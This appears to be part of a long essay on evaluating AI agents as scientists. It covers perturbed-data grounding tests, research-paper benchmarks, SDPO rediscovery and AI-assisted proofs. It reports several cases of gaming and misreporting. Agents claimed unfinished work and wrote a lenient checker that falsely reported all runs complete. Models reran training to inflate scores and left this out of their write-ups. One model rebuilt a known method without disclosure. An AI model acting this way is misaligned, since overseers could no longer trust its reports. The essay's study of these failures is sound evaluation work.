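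Zhang and Li work through a question about endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. An agent receives a file recording how active each gene is in individual cells from a human hamstring tendon. It has to say which of four genes (PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7) the researchers used to identify the endothelial cells. The official answer is PECAM1.

To find out which answer the data support, Zhang and Li calculate each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtract its average in all the other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the best marker. They then make three altered copies of the file and repeat the calculation on each:

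| Version | What Zhang and Li changed | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | PECAM1 |
| Shuffled | The order of cells and genes, and the names of cells and donors | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

In 16 runs with six agents, every agent answered PECAM1 on the original and shuffled files, and still chose it after Zhang and Li deleted it from the dataset. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Only Claude Haiku 4.5 stated that the data couldn't settle the question, and it did so in all three of its runs.

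When the two genes' values were swapped, five runs switched to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, the 11 that ignored the change got full marks and the five that followed the evidence got zero.

### Why one run can't show that an answer is grounded

Zhang and Li sketch a proof that nobody can establish grounding by examining a single run. Suppose two agents produce the same record, and it looks excellent. Each opens the original file, compares the four genes and answers PECAM1. The agents differ only in what they would do with the reversed file, where one would switch to PAX7 and the other would still answer PECAM1.

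A grader who sees only the runs on the original file gets identical records from the two agents and has to give them the same mark, even though only one agent's answer depends on the data. Such a pair is conceivable for any record, so grading a single run cannot prove that an answer depends on the data, however carefully the grader reads the reasoning.

This argument is a more precise version of Roitblat's objection to benchmark scores, and it has the same limit, since a record of careful analysis can be good evidence without being proof. It also applies to Zhang and Li's method, since two agents could respond identically to all four files and differently to a fifth. Testing more versions makes such a coincidence less likely but can't rule it out.

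### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li's measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), is the share of cases in which an agent passes three checks:

EGA = P[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags the gap) and a(R) = c′ ]

E is the original data, W is the data with the evidence withdrawn, and R is the data with the evidence reversed. The agent's answer on E is a(E), the official answer is c, and the answer that R supports is c′. The agent must answer c on E and c′ on R. On W, it must change its original answer or say that the data can't settle the question.

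For the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16 out of 16, but EGA is only three out of 16. Those three are the Haiku runs, which reported the missing gene and then followed the swap. Two GPT-5.6 Terra runs also followed the swap, but they had still chosen PECAM1 after it was deleted, without reporting that the data were insufficient. They seem to have ruled out the other genes, which are well-known markers of other cell types, and so used some evidence but not the evidence for PECAM1 itself.

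### Results from 18 questions

The questions came from BAISBench, a set of 193 based on published studies of individual cells. Zhang and Li found that only 22 could be decided by a single statistic computed from the supplied data. They dropped four of those because the data didn't support the benchmark's official answer, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies. Each Claude or GPT model ran three times on each version. Biomni, a harness designed for biomedical research, ran once with Claude Sonnet 5. No agent had web access.

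| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | – | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude models scored 95 per cent with the data and 83 per cent without it, and their EGA was 41 per cent. The data added just 12 points to their accuracy, so someone who saw only the 95 per cent would probably overestimate how well the models analysed cells.

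Random variation doesn't explain the changes in the Claude models' answers. The models gave the same answer on the shuffled files as on the originals 98 per cent of the time, which is also how often two runs on the original file agreed.

The Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the marks on the withdrawn files, but they had to choose one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the models chose it in 57 per cent of runs on withdrawn data and never on intact data. Their marks for the original answer fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The models could often tell that the evidence was missing, and had guessed partly because the question format required an answer.

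Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, so the two measures rank the agents very differently. With only six agents, this could be chance. Haiku's EGA was also higher because it sometimes changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA, which requires an agent to say that something is missing, every agent scores between 17 and 28 per cent.

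The percentages are rough because they come from only 18 questions. For example, the 95 per cent interval for how often Claude Sonnet 5 follows reversed evidence runs from 30 to 74 per cent.

### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data or because it already believes something else. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions and their files with meaningless codes. This left the data unchanged but kept the agents from recognising most of the genes.

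| Claude models, ten questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The models could evidently do the analysis, since their accuracy with the data hardly changed. They followed the reversed evidence far more often when they had no strong expectation about the answer, and the GPT models showed the same pattern. This is the study's best evidence that the models' prior knowledge interferes with their use of the data.

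Prior knowledge does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, the Claude models, when given the real names, should have followed the reversal less often on questions they had answered correctly without data. They followed it in 62 per cent of runs on those questions and 57 per cent of runs on the others. The codes also removed other clues that names provide, so they may have changed more than the models' expectations.

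Hiding the names didn't stop the models from answering by elimination. After Zhang and Li deleted the right gene, the models often checked the remaining three, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one. They still earned 52 per cent of the marks for the original answer.

Zhang and Li also used four statistical-genetics problems with computer-generated data, where agents have little to remember. In one, an agent estimates how much more strongly two stretches of DNA interact in patients than in a comparison group. Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87. When the researchers swapped the two groups, its answer correctly changed sign, to −1.87. But the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so it scored zero both times. Its answer depended on the data but was still wrong, the reverse of the PECAM1 case.

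### When the data look wrong

A biologist might object that the agents that kept PECAM1 were sensible. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and a file that shows PAX7 instead probably contains a mistake. Bayes' rule supports this objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the biologist starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of PECAM1 over PAX7, and that one file in 1,000 has its labels swapped. The strange file is then about 1,000 times more likely if PAX7 is the real marker, which lowers the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of PECAM1, so she should still answer PECAM1 and suspect the file.

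She would also be right, because Zhang and Li had tampered with it. In another question, they moved the values for RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the result contradicted known biology, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods". Its diagnosis was close to what had happened, but the model failed the reversal check.

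The wording of some questions strengthens the objection. For example, the PECAM1 question asks which gene researchers used to identify the cells, and altering a copy of their data doesn't change which gene they used.

Zhang and Li reply that EGA doesn't penalise prior knowledge, because an agent can know the answer and still respond when the evidence changes. This isn't quite true of the reversal check. An agent gets credit for reporting a conflict when the evidence is missing, but not when it is reversed, so one that keeps its answer for a good, clearly stated reason fails that check.

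Their other replies are more persuasive. In most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict, whereas a scientist who distrusts a measurement should say so. The agents also sometimes kept their answers when nothing looked suspicious. Some reversals changed only the proportions of different cells, which vary naturally, and the agents changed their answers to match these 67 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent overall. The objection therefore accounts for some of the failures, but probably not most.

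The agents' own ratings suggest that they often detected a conflict between their answers and the data. Zhang and Li asked them to rate how well the data supported each answer. After a reversal, the Claude models claimed full support in 84 per cent of the runs where they followed the evidence, but in only 13 per cent of those where they kept the original answer. A fairer test could use these ratings to give credit to an agent that keeps its answer but reports that the data contradict it.

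### Graders with the same blind spot

Some benchmarks use a language model to grade an agent's analysis as well as its answer. Zhang and Li tried this with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it the official answer and a condensed record of each run without mentioning that they might have altered the data. It graded a run that followed reversed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random grading. The benchmark's own scoring rule did about as badly.

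When Zhang and Li told the grader that matching the official answer wasn't enough, the figure rose to 82 per cent. The grader still gave some credit to answers that the agent couldn't have derived from the file because the data had been withdrawn. They could measure the improvement only because they had the altered files and knew which runs had followed the evidence.

### The work involved

Zhang and Li built and checked every altered dataset by hand. Each version needs its own complete run, and their study used 2,944 runs for 22 questions and problems. They also had to prevent agents from detecting the edits in other ways. During development, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file, so they then rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

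WorldTest uses invented worlds to avoid the problem of real-world knowledge, but researchers have to program each world and design three tests for it. Warrier and colleagues gave each model only one attempt at each task because of the expense. Their agents choose what to investigate, while Zhang and Li's agents can do so only within a dataset someone else collected. But the worlds in WorldTest are small grids, and the researchers leave physical simulations, robots and worlds with several agents to later work.

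Both methods require the tester to know the right response to a change. Warrier and colleagues know it because they wrote the rules, and Zhang and Li know it because a simple calculation gives the answer. This requirement excluded 171 of the 193 BAISBench questions, even though all of them came from studies whose conclusions were already published.

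## Unsolved research problems and new theories as tests

Zhang and Li could score their agents only because they knew how a sound answer should change when the data changed. Unsolved research problems are attractive as tests because an agent can't recall an answer that nobody has found, but the tester also has no known answer to mark the work against.

Open problems also require judgments that games and prepared datasets don't. A player in ARC-AGI-3 finds out when it has finished a level, but a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, whether a failed experiment reflects a bad idea or only a bad experiment, and when the work is good enough to publish.

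### Grading without an answer key

Scientists usually judge research by peer review. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that conference reviews can show whether an AI system does good research. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees reached different verdicts on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have turned down about half of the papers that got in. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted. If each paper had, say, a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

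Language models can review papers quickly and cheaply. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as human experts, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected outright. Judging an idea on paper is also a poor substitute for trying it. *Into the Unknown* cites research in which AI-generated ideas looked novel but lost most of their novelty once somebody carried them out.

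*Into the Unknown* uses rubrics. Before any agent starts, a scientist lists the conditions a good paper must meet, and a judge later answers narrow questions, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. These questions are easier to answer consistently than whether the paper is good science. But the list contains only what the scientist thought of, so an important result the scientist didn't expect earns no credit.

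Testers can also check whether a model can match a discovery made after its training data ends. The known solution gives them a clear standard, but each problem soon stops being useful, because the next model may well have been trained on the paper reporting the discovery.

### Fifteen directions from working scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Each had to be unpublished, possible to do entirely by computer, and worth publishing if done well. Some involved improving a method, and about half were exploratory. One builds on the finding that people perceive the difference between two very unlike colours as smaller than the sum of the small steps between them. The task is to determine whether this effect depends on the eye's separate types of colour receptor. Another task is to determine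 how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

The agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions that the agent's own paper had to meet. It had internet access and no time limit, and the harness could restart it up to five times if it stopped before finishing. The conditions covered integrity (no fabricated or unverifiable claims), completeness (all the required files and records) and sufficiency (the scientist's own standard of success). GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed at least three times.

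Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity, of 15 | Integrity items passed | Scientists' other items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
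| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 submissions. In 85 submissions, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 submissions included claims of work that the agent hadn't completed. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete.

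The overall success rate was zero partly because the marking was strict, with a single failed item enough to fail a paper. If an agent had an 84 per cent chance of passing each of 30 independent items, which is about GPT-6 Astra's rate on the scientists' conditions, it would pass all 30 on only about one paper in 200. When the researchers lowered the pass mark to 90 per cent of the items, GPT-6 Astra met the standard for sufficiency on four of its 15 papers. Still, the scientists considered every condition necessary, and 83 of the 135 papers missed a scientific target, which is a more serious failure than a missing file. GPT-6 Astra also judged its own work and came top, so it may have favoured itself, but none of its papers passed overall.

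The researchers read the records of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of runs from the launcher instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Like the triple 8-10-12 in the number task, this check would have given a "yes" whether or not the agent was right.

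In 34 of the runs, the agent reported that it had missed a requirement instead of trying to meet it. More time probably wouldn't have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers were much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, even though GPT-5.6 Sol typically worked for 2.9 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro for 19.5.

### Questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then had the paper's authors review the agent's work. These reviewers had spent months on the same question, so they knew the subject very well.

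One question was how the personas a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it is meant for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The reviewers gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

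The agents did all the engineering, including searching the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at this work. Their first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the reviewers' own early ideas, but they had trouble testing them. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the project's paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

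The agents treated weak evidence as strong. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a small experiment will miss the effect half the time even if the idea is right. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers the probability to a third, which is a reason to run a better experiment rather than giving up on the idea.

The agents were much slower to give up on the project as a whole. They repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and in 15 rounds their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. So the same agent could revise its hypotheses too readily and its overall plan not readily enough, and a single score for "willingness to revise" would not show this difference.

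GPT-5.6 Sol, in a different harness, had similar trouble with the question about tables. It spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best idea at full scale. It did find a real dataset of the right kind, whereas Claude had mostly worked without one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews so that others can check their interpretation. In their companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they will repeat the exercise regularly to see how quickly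 the weaknesses disappear.

### Matching a recent discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that withheld a known result from the models: SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and was told to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one.

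Neither model's method came close to SDPO. By a generous estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after comparing methods at equal running times and excluding gains made by breaking the task's rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

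Both models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result. If scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

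By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models with knowledge of SDPO had come out. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, even though neither had to invent anything, so carrying out an idea must be difficult in itself.

This was one discovery, and the researchers who made it were not a random sample, because testers pick papers like this one for their success. Others may have looked for a better training method at the same time and failed. Since no people were tested under the same conditions as the models, the result shows that the models fell short of a recent human success, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher. TasteVal did test people under the same conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the experts,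 though on problems with a quick and clear measure of success.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a newer test of 25 open-ended machine-learning challenges, in which agents had 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Results from models released in the summer of 2026 may already be out of date.

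### Dishonest or careless?

The three studies' findings on honesty seem to conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers for *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues read the same model's logs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more appealing; if anything, it repeatedly dropped exciting claims in favor of dull ones.

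Much of this depends on definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that would help the paper succeed, while the integrity rubric also covers mismatches between a paper and its code, which can result from carelessness. Kirgis and colleagues also told the main agent to double-check its assistants' work, and it caught five false or invented results before they reached the final draft. Owen and Bye's case is more troubling because the models' records show that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores.

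Careless reporting undermines a test of the experimental cycle about as much as dishonest reporting does. In either case, someone who reads only the finished paper can't tell which experiments the agent ran, let alone whether it learned from them.

### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

In the same months, AI systems solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Willison reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI resolved it with an unreleased model. The proof, published in September 2026, shows that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

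On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

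Mathematicians run something like the experimental cycle. They guess that an approach will work, try it on an easier case, see where it fails and change it. Under the definition used here, trying the easier case is an experiment if they do it to find out whether the approach is sound. Alpöge's account fits this pattern. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first explored an easier setting, then directed the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that an important suggestion near the end came from Claude. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes him: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

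In both cases, people supplied the question and some of the direction. Buckmaster credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the basic idea behind his and Alpöge's work on fluids. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody needed to come up with it or decide whether it was worth proving. The proofs are evidence that AI systems can form and revise hypotheses about how to reach a given goal, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the goal.

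An earlier attempt comes a little closer to that. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result about the function at the centre of it. Claude offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The result went through a computer check, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians worked out how it related to earlier research. The agent in the project on tables also changed its aim when its first one failed, but it reached a conclusion its evidence couldn't support.

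### Does a proof count as evidence?

Roitblat holds that once people have turned a problem into a well-structured one, only comparatively simple computation remains. The Riemann hypothesis is as well structured as a problem can be, with an exact statement and a definite check, yet mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years, so it is hard to call the remaining work simple. The proof is also hard to explain as recall, since there was no earlier proof to remember, or as practice with a narrow format. If general intelligence means coping with what one hasn't specifically prepared for, the proof must count as some evidence of it.

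Proving theorems with a proof checker is a weaker test of revising beliefs in light of evidence, because the checker gives unusually good evidence. Bisht and colleagues point out that a checker either accepts a result or reports the error within seconds. In their main example, the search for better battery materials, a calculation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. They accept that AI systems may do autonomous research in mathematics but deny that this carries over to the natural sciences.

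Epoch AI's test supports part of this view, because the models failed even though a numerical score clearly defined success. But each trial took a lot of computing and the score varied by chance, which gave the models something to exploit, whereas a sound proof checker rejects a false theorem no matter how many times it is submitted.

Commentators disagree about how far the ability behind the proof extends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they may not reach far beyond mathematics and programming. These views differ less than they seem to, because much of science can't be definitely tested, at least not quickly. The systems involved may also partly explain the contrast with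 the failed research papers. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Navier–Stokes problem, and according to *Live Science* about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave each project six days and $3,000.

It is too early to say whether the Riemann proof contains a new idea. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. But no person has read all 17 million lines of the proof, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A checker can confirm that a proof is correct without showing what is original in it. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written an unfinished 900-page draft proof without it,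 which mathematicians are still working through.

### A new enzyme system and two disputes over credit

The best-known biological discovery by AI in 2026 is harder to assess. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. The search involved hypotheses, since the agents had to decide which patterns in the data might be meaningful. But according to CNN, nobody knew in early October what the enzyme system does. Finding out will take laboratory experiments, so the hypothesis that matters most to biologists was still untested then.

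CNN also reports a dispute over who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it's more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them.

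The Navier–Stokes result led to a similar dispute. Willison says that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool heavily, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, after which rumours spread among mathematicians. According to *Live Science*, Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model.

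Whoever is right, these disputes weaken the main attraction of open problems as tests. A problem may be open in the published literature while somebody already has most of the answer, and researchers now type their unfinished ideas into the systems that others want to test. A competitor who hears a rumour that a certain approach works also learns which hypothesis to try. A tester would need a full record of what people told an AI to use its discovery as evidence of what it can do by itself. Both disputes would be easier to settle if such records were public.

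### Good students and questioners

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks most tests wrongly reward predicting the expected answer. In a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, he recalls that he got top marks throughout his education because he could predict the answers his teachers wanted, and then found he was a mediocre researcher. He argues that even the hardest AI benchmarks consist of questions that somebody else wrote and that have definite answers, whereas a scientist like Copernicus or Einstein asks a question that goes against what everyone has learned. Wolf would test whether a model can challenge what it learned in training and build a bold proposal on a small hint.

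His complaint applies to several of the tests above. In *Into the Unknown* the scientist supplies the direction, and in the shadow evaluations the original authors supply the question. The Riemann hypothesis was also an existing question, which mathematicians had been asking about since 1859.

Bisht and colleagues give two reasons to expect AI to be weak at questioning. Models learn from published papers, which leave out most failures and favour ideas that fit current theory. Developers then adjust the models to give answers that human raters like, which narrows the range of their answers. When the researchers asked 12 leading models from four companies for hypotheses in two natural sciences, the models converged on similar ideas. This may not always be a fault, since a field can have an obvious next hypothesis, and human experts might converge too.

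In a study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics studied across science shrank by almost 5 per cent. People chose those topics, so the study doesn't show what an AI would choose. But if researchers pick problems because AI can help with them, a list of AI discoveries will make AI look better at science in general than it is.

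Wolf's argument also has a weakness, because most questions that go against accepted knowledge are bad ones, and a model that challenged everything would be useless. Someone has to judge which challenges are worth pursuing, often years before the evidence is in, and Shechtman's critics judged wrongly. Good students also make real discoveries, for example by proving a famous conjecture that someone else posed.

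### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that would answer Wolf. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

A system in this position would have had many of the ideas and observations it needed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, two years later, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. No one had yet proposed that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or found the equations to describe it. So the test would mostly measure how well a system forms a hypothesis and checks it against existing data, and would reveal little about how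 well it chooses new experiments.

Einstein's work also shows how difficult it would be to grade the intermediate steps. In 1913, he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an earlier version of the theory accounted for less than half of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Einstein kept that version for another two years. Rewarding either prompt revision or persistence would mislead a grader here, as it would have with Uranus and Vulcan.

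Researchers have started to train models only on old texts. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model trained on English texts published before 1931. It could write a few very simple computer programs when given examples, although modern computers didn't exist when its texts were published. This is a small sign of learning something new, but it is very far from producing a theory of gravity. Its output also included some facts about the Second World War, so later material had got into its training data despite the filtering. Misdated scans and modern introductions to old books are obvious ways for this to happen, and even one modern footnote about curved space could invalidate the Einstein test.

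The tester can also introduce hindsight. Hassabis's date falls just after the most important hints, and he asks about gravity because we know the breakthrough came there. A physicist in 1911 had to choose between gravity, the structure of the atom, the new quantum ideas and much else, with no guarantee that work on any of them would succeed. If the tester then asks the system what Mercury's orbit might imply about space, the tester has already done most of the inventing. A grader who knows the theory may also read more into a vague remark about geometry than anyone would have at the time.

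An even simpler objection is that nearly everyone would fail. Thousands of physicists had the same information in 1911, and almost none of them were on the way to general relativity. They were still generally intelligent, so failing the test would be almost no evidence that a system isn't. Hassabis could answer that he wants a test that leaves no doubt when a system passes, not one that every generally intelligent system must pass. But then the test can't serve as a measure, because every system that falls short of Einstein gets the same score.

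Even a system that passes the test might have been lucky. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance of writing down the right idea, and the tester runs it 1,000 times, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 63 per cent. The tester will spot that run because they know the answer, but nobody in 1911 could have picked it out from the other 999. A fair version of the test would make the system choose its own best theory and give its reasons, and would repeat the exercise with other discoveries and other dates. Bisht and colleagues suggest a central register for all hypotheses that AI systems generate, which would help with present-day science by letting anyone count the wrong hypotheses as well as the right ones.

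### ARC-AGI-4

After GPT-6 Astra passed ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test invention, and Faisal expects it in early 2027.

A set of small tasks could avoid several of the problems with the Einstein test. If ordinary people can do the tasks, as with the earlier versions, a model that fails them lacks an ability that ordinary people have. With a hundred tasks, one lucky guess barely changes the score. Invented worlds also have no history that a model could have read about, and DiscoverPhysics has shown that such a world can require a concept the solver doesn't start with, such as matter it can't see.

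Scoring is harder. To mark a task automatically, its designers need to know what counts as success, and the easiest way to know is to have thought of the idea first. The solver's invention would then be new only to the solver. This is reasonable to measure, since most of what people work out for themselves is new only to them. But developers could have models generate and solve millions of similar tasks, as they could for the earlier versions, and an idea that a model has met many times in practice is no longer an invention. Designers could instead reward any idea that works, including ones they hadn't thought of, but they would then need a way to recognise good ideas they had never seen, as peer reviewers already do.

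## Whether skill at experiment amounts to general intelligence

ARC-AGI-4 could measure invention well and still be a poor guide to general intelligence. Some people learn without experimenting, which casts doubt on premise 2, that coping with the unfamiliar requires testing and revising hypotheses. There are also machines that can experiment in one field and do nothing else. They cast doubt on conclusion 5, that a test of the whole experimental cycle is better evidence of general intelligence than a static puzzle.

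### Learning without experiments

People learn in many ways, such as watching a colleague, following a recipe, or pressing buttons on an unfamiliar remote control until the television comes on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's list of the abilities that matter for general intelligence. It treats learning by watching others, by reward and punishment, and by practice as separate abilities, and defines all three without mentioning hypotheses. It lists generating hypotheses and experiments separately, under problem solving.

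Some animals adapt without anything like a hypothesis. Water fleas, for example, can grow a protective helmet. Alison Gopnik's *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) explains that a flea's body first samples how many predators are about and then commits to one form. This works because evolution has already fixed both what the body detects and which forms it can take.

Imitation is a harder case for premise 2. Deutsch answers that an imitator has to guess what each action is for, and research on children gives this some support. Children who copy an adult using a tool often include steps that do nothing, but Gopnik reports that how much they copy depends on what they know about the tool, whether the adult seemed to act on purpose, and whether the action might be a ritual. This suggests that they are guessing at reasons. However, a child who guesses correctly can copy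 the action without ever testing the guess, so Deutsch's answer supports the need for hypotheses but not the need for experiments.

A better reply is that instruction and imitation only pass on solutions that somebody first had to find. Premise 2 could therefore be restricted to problems that nobody within reach has solved. This claim is narrower, but it covers the situations in which general intelligence matters most.

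Trial and error can solve new problems, but only small ones. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and someone who tries them in turn will need about 5,000 attempts on average. Someone who correctly suspects that each dial clicks faintly at its correct digit can test one dial at a time and will need at most 40 turns. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible as a claim about coping efficiently with new problems than as a claim about coping with them at all.

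Many adults also experiment badly, as most of Wason's students did. *Where science starts* (Cook, Goodman and Schulz, 2011) reviews research in which students had trouble designing controlled experiments and anticipating which results would count against a hypothesis. If general intelligence required skill at experiment, many people would seem to lack general intelligence. Cook and colleagues reply that such studies often use complicated problems about real phenomena, such as density or balance, where students' existing beliefs interfere. They tested for the skill in a much simpler setting, among children too young to have studied science.

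### Preschoolers and a music machine

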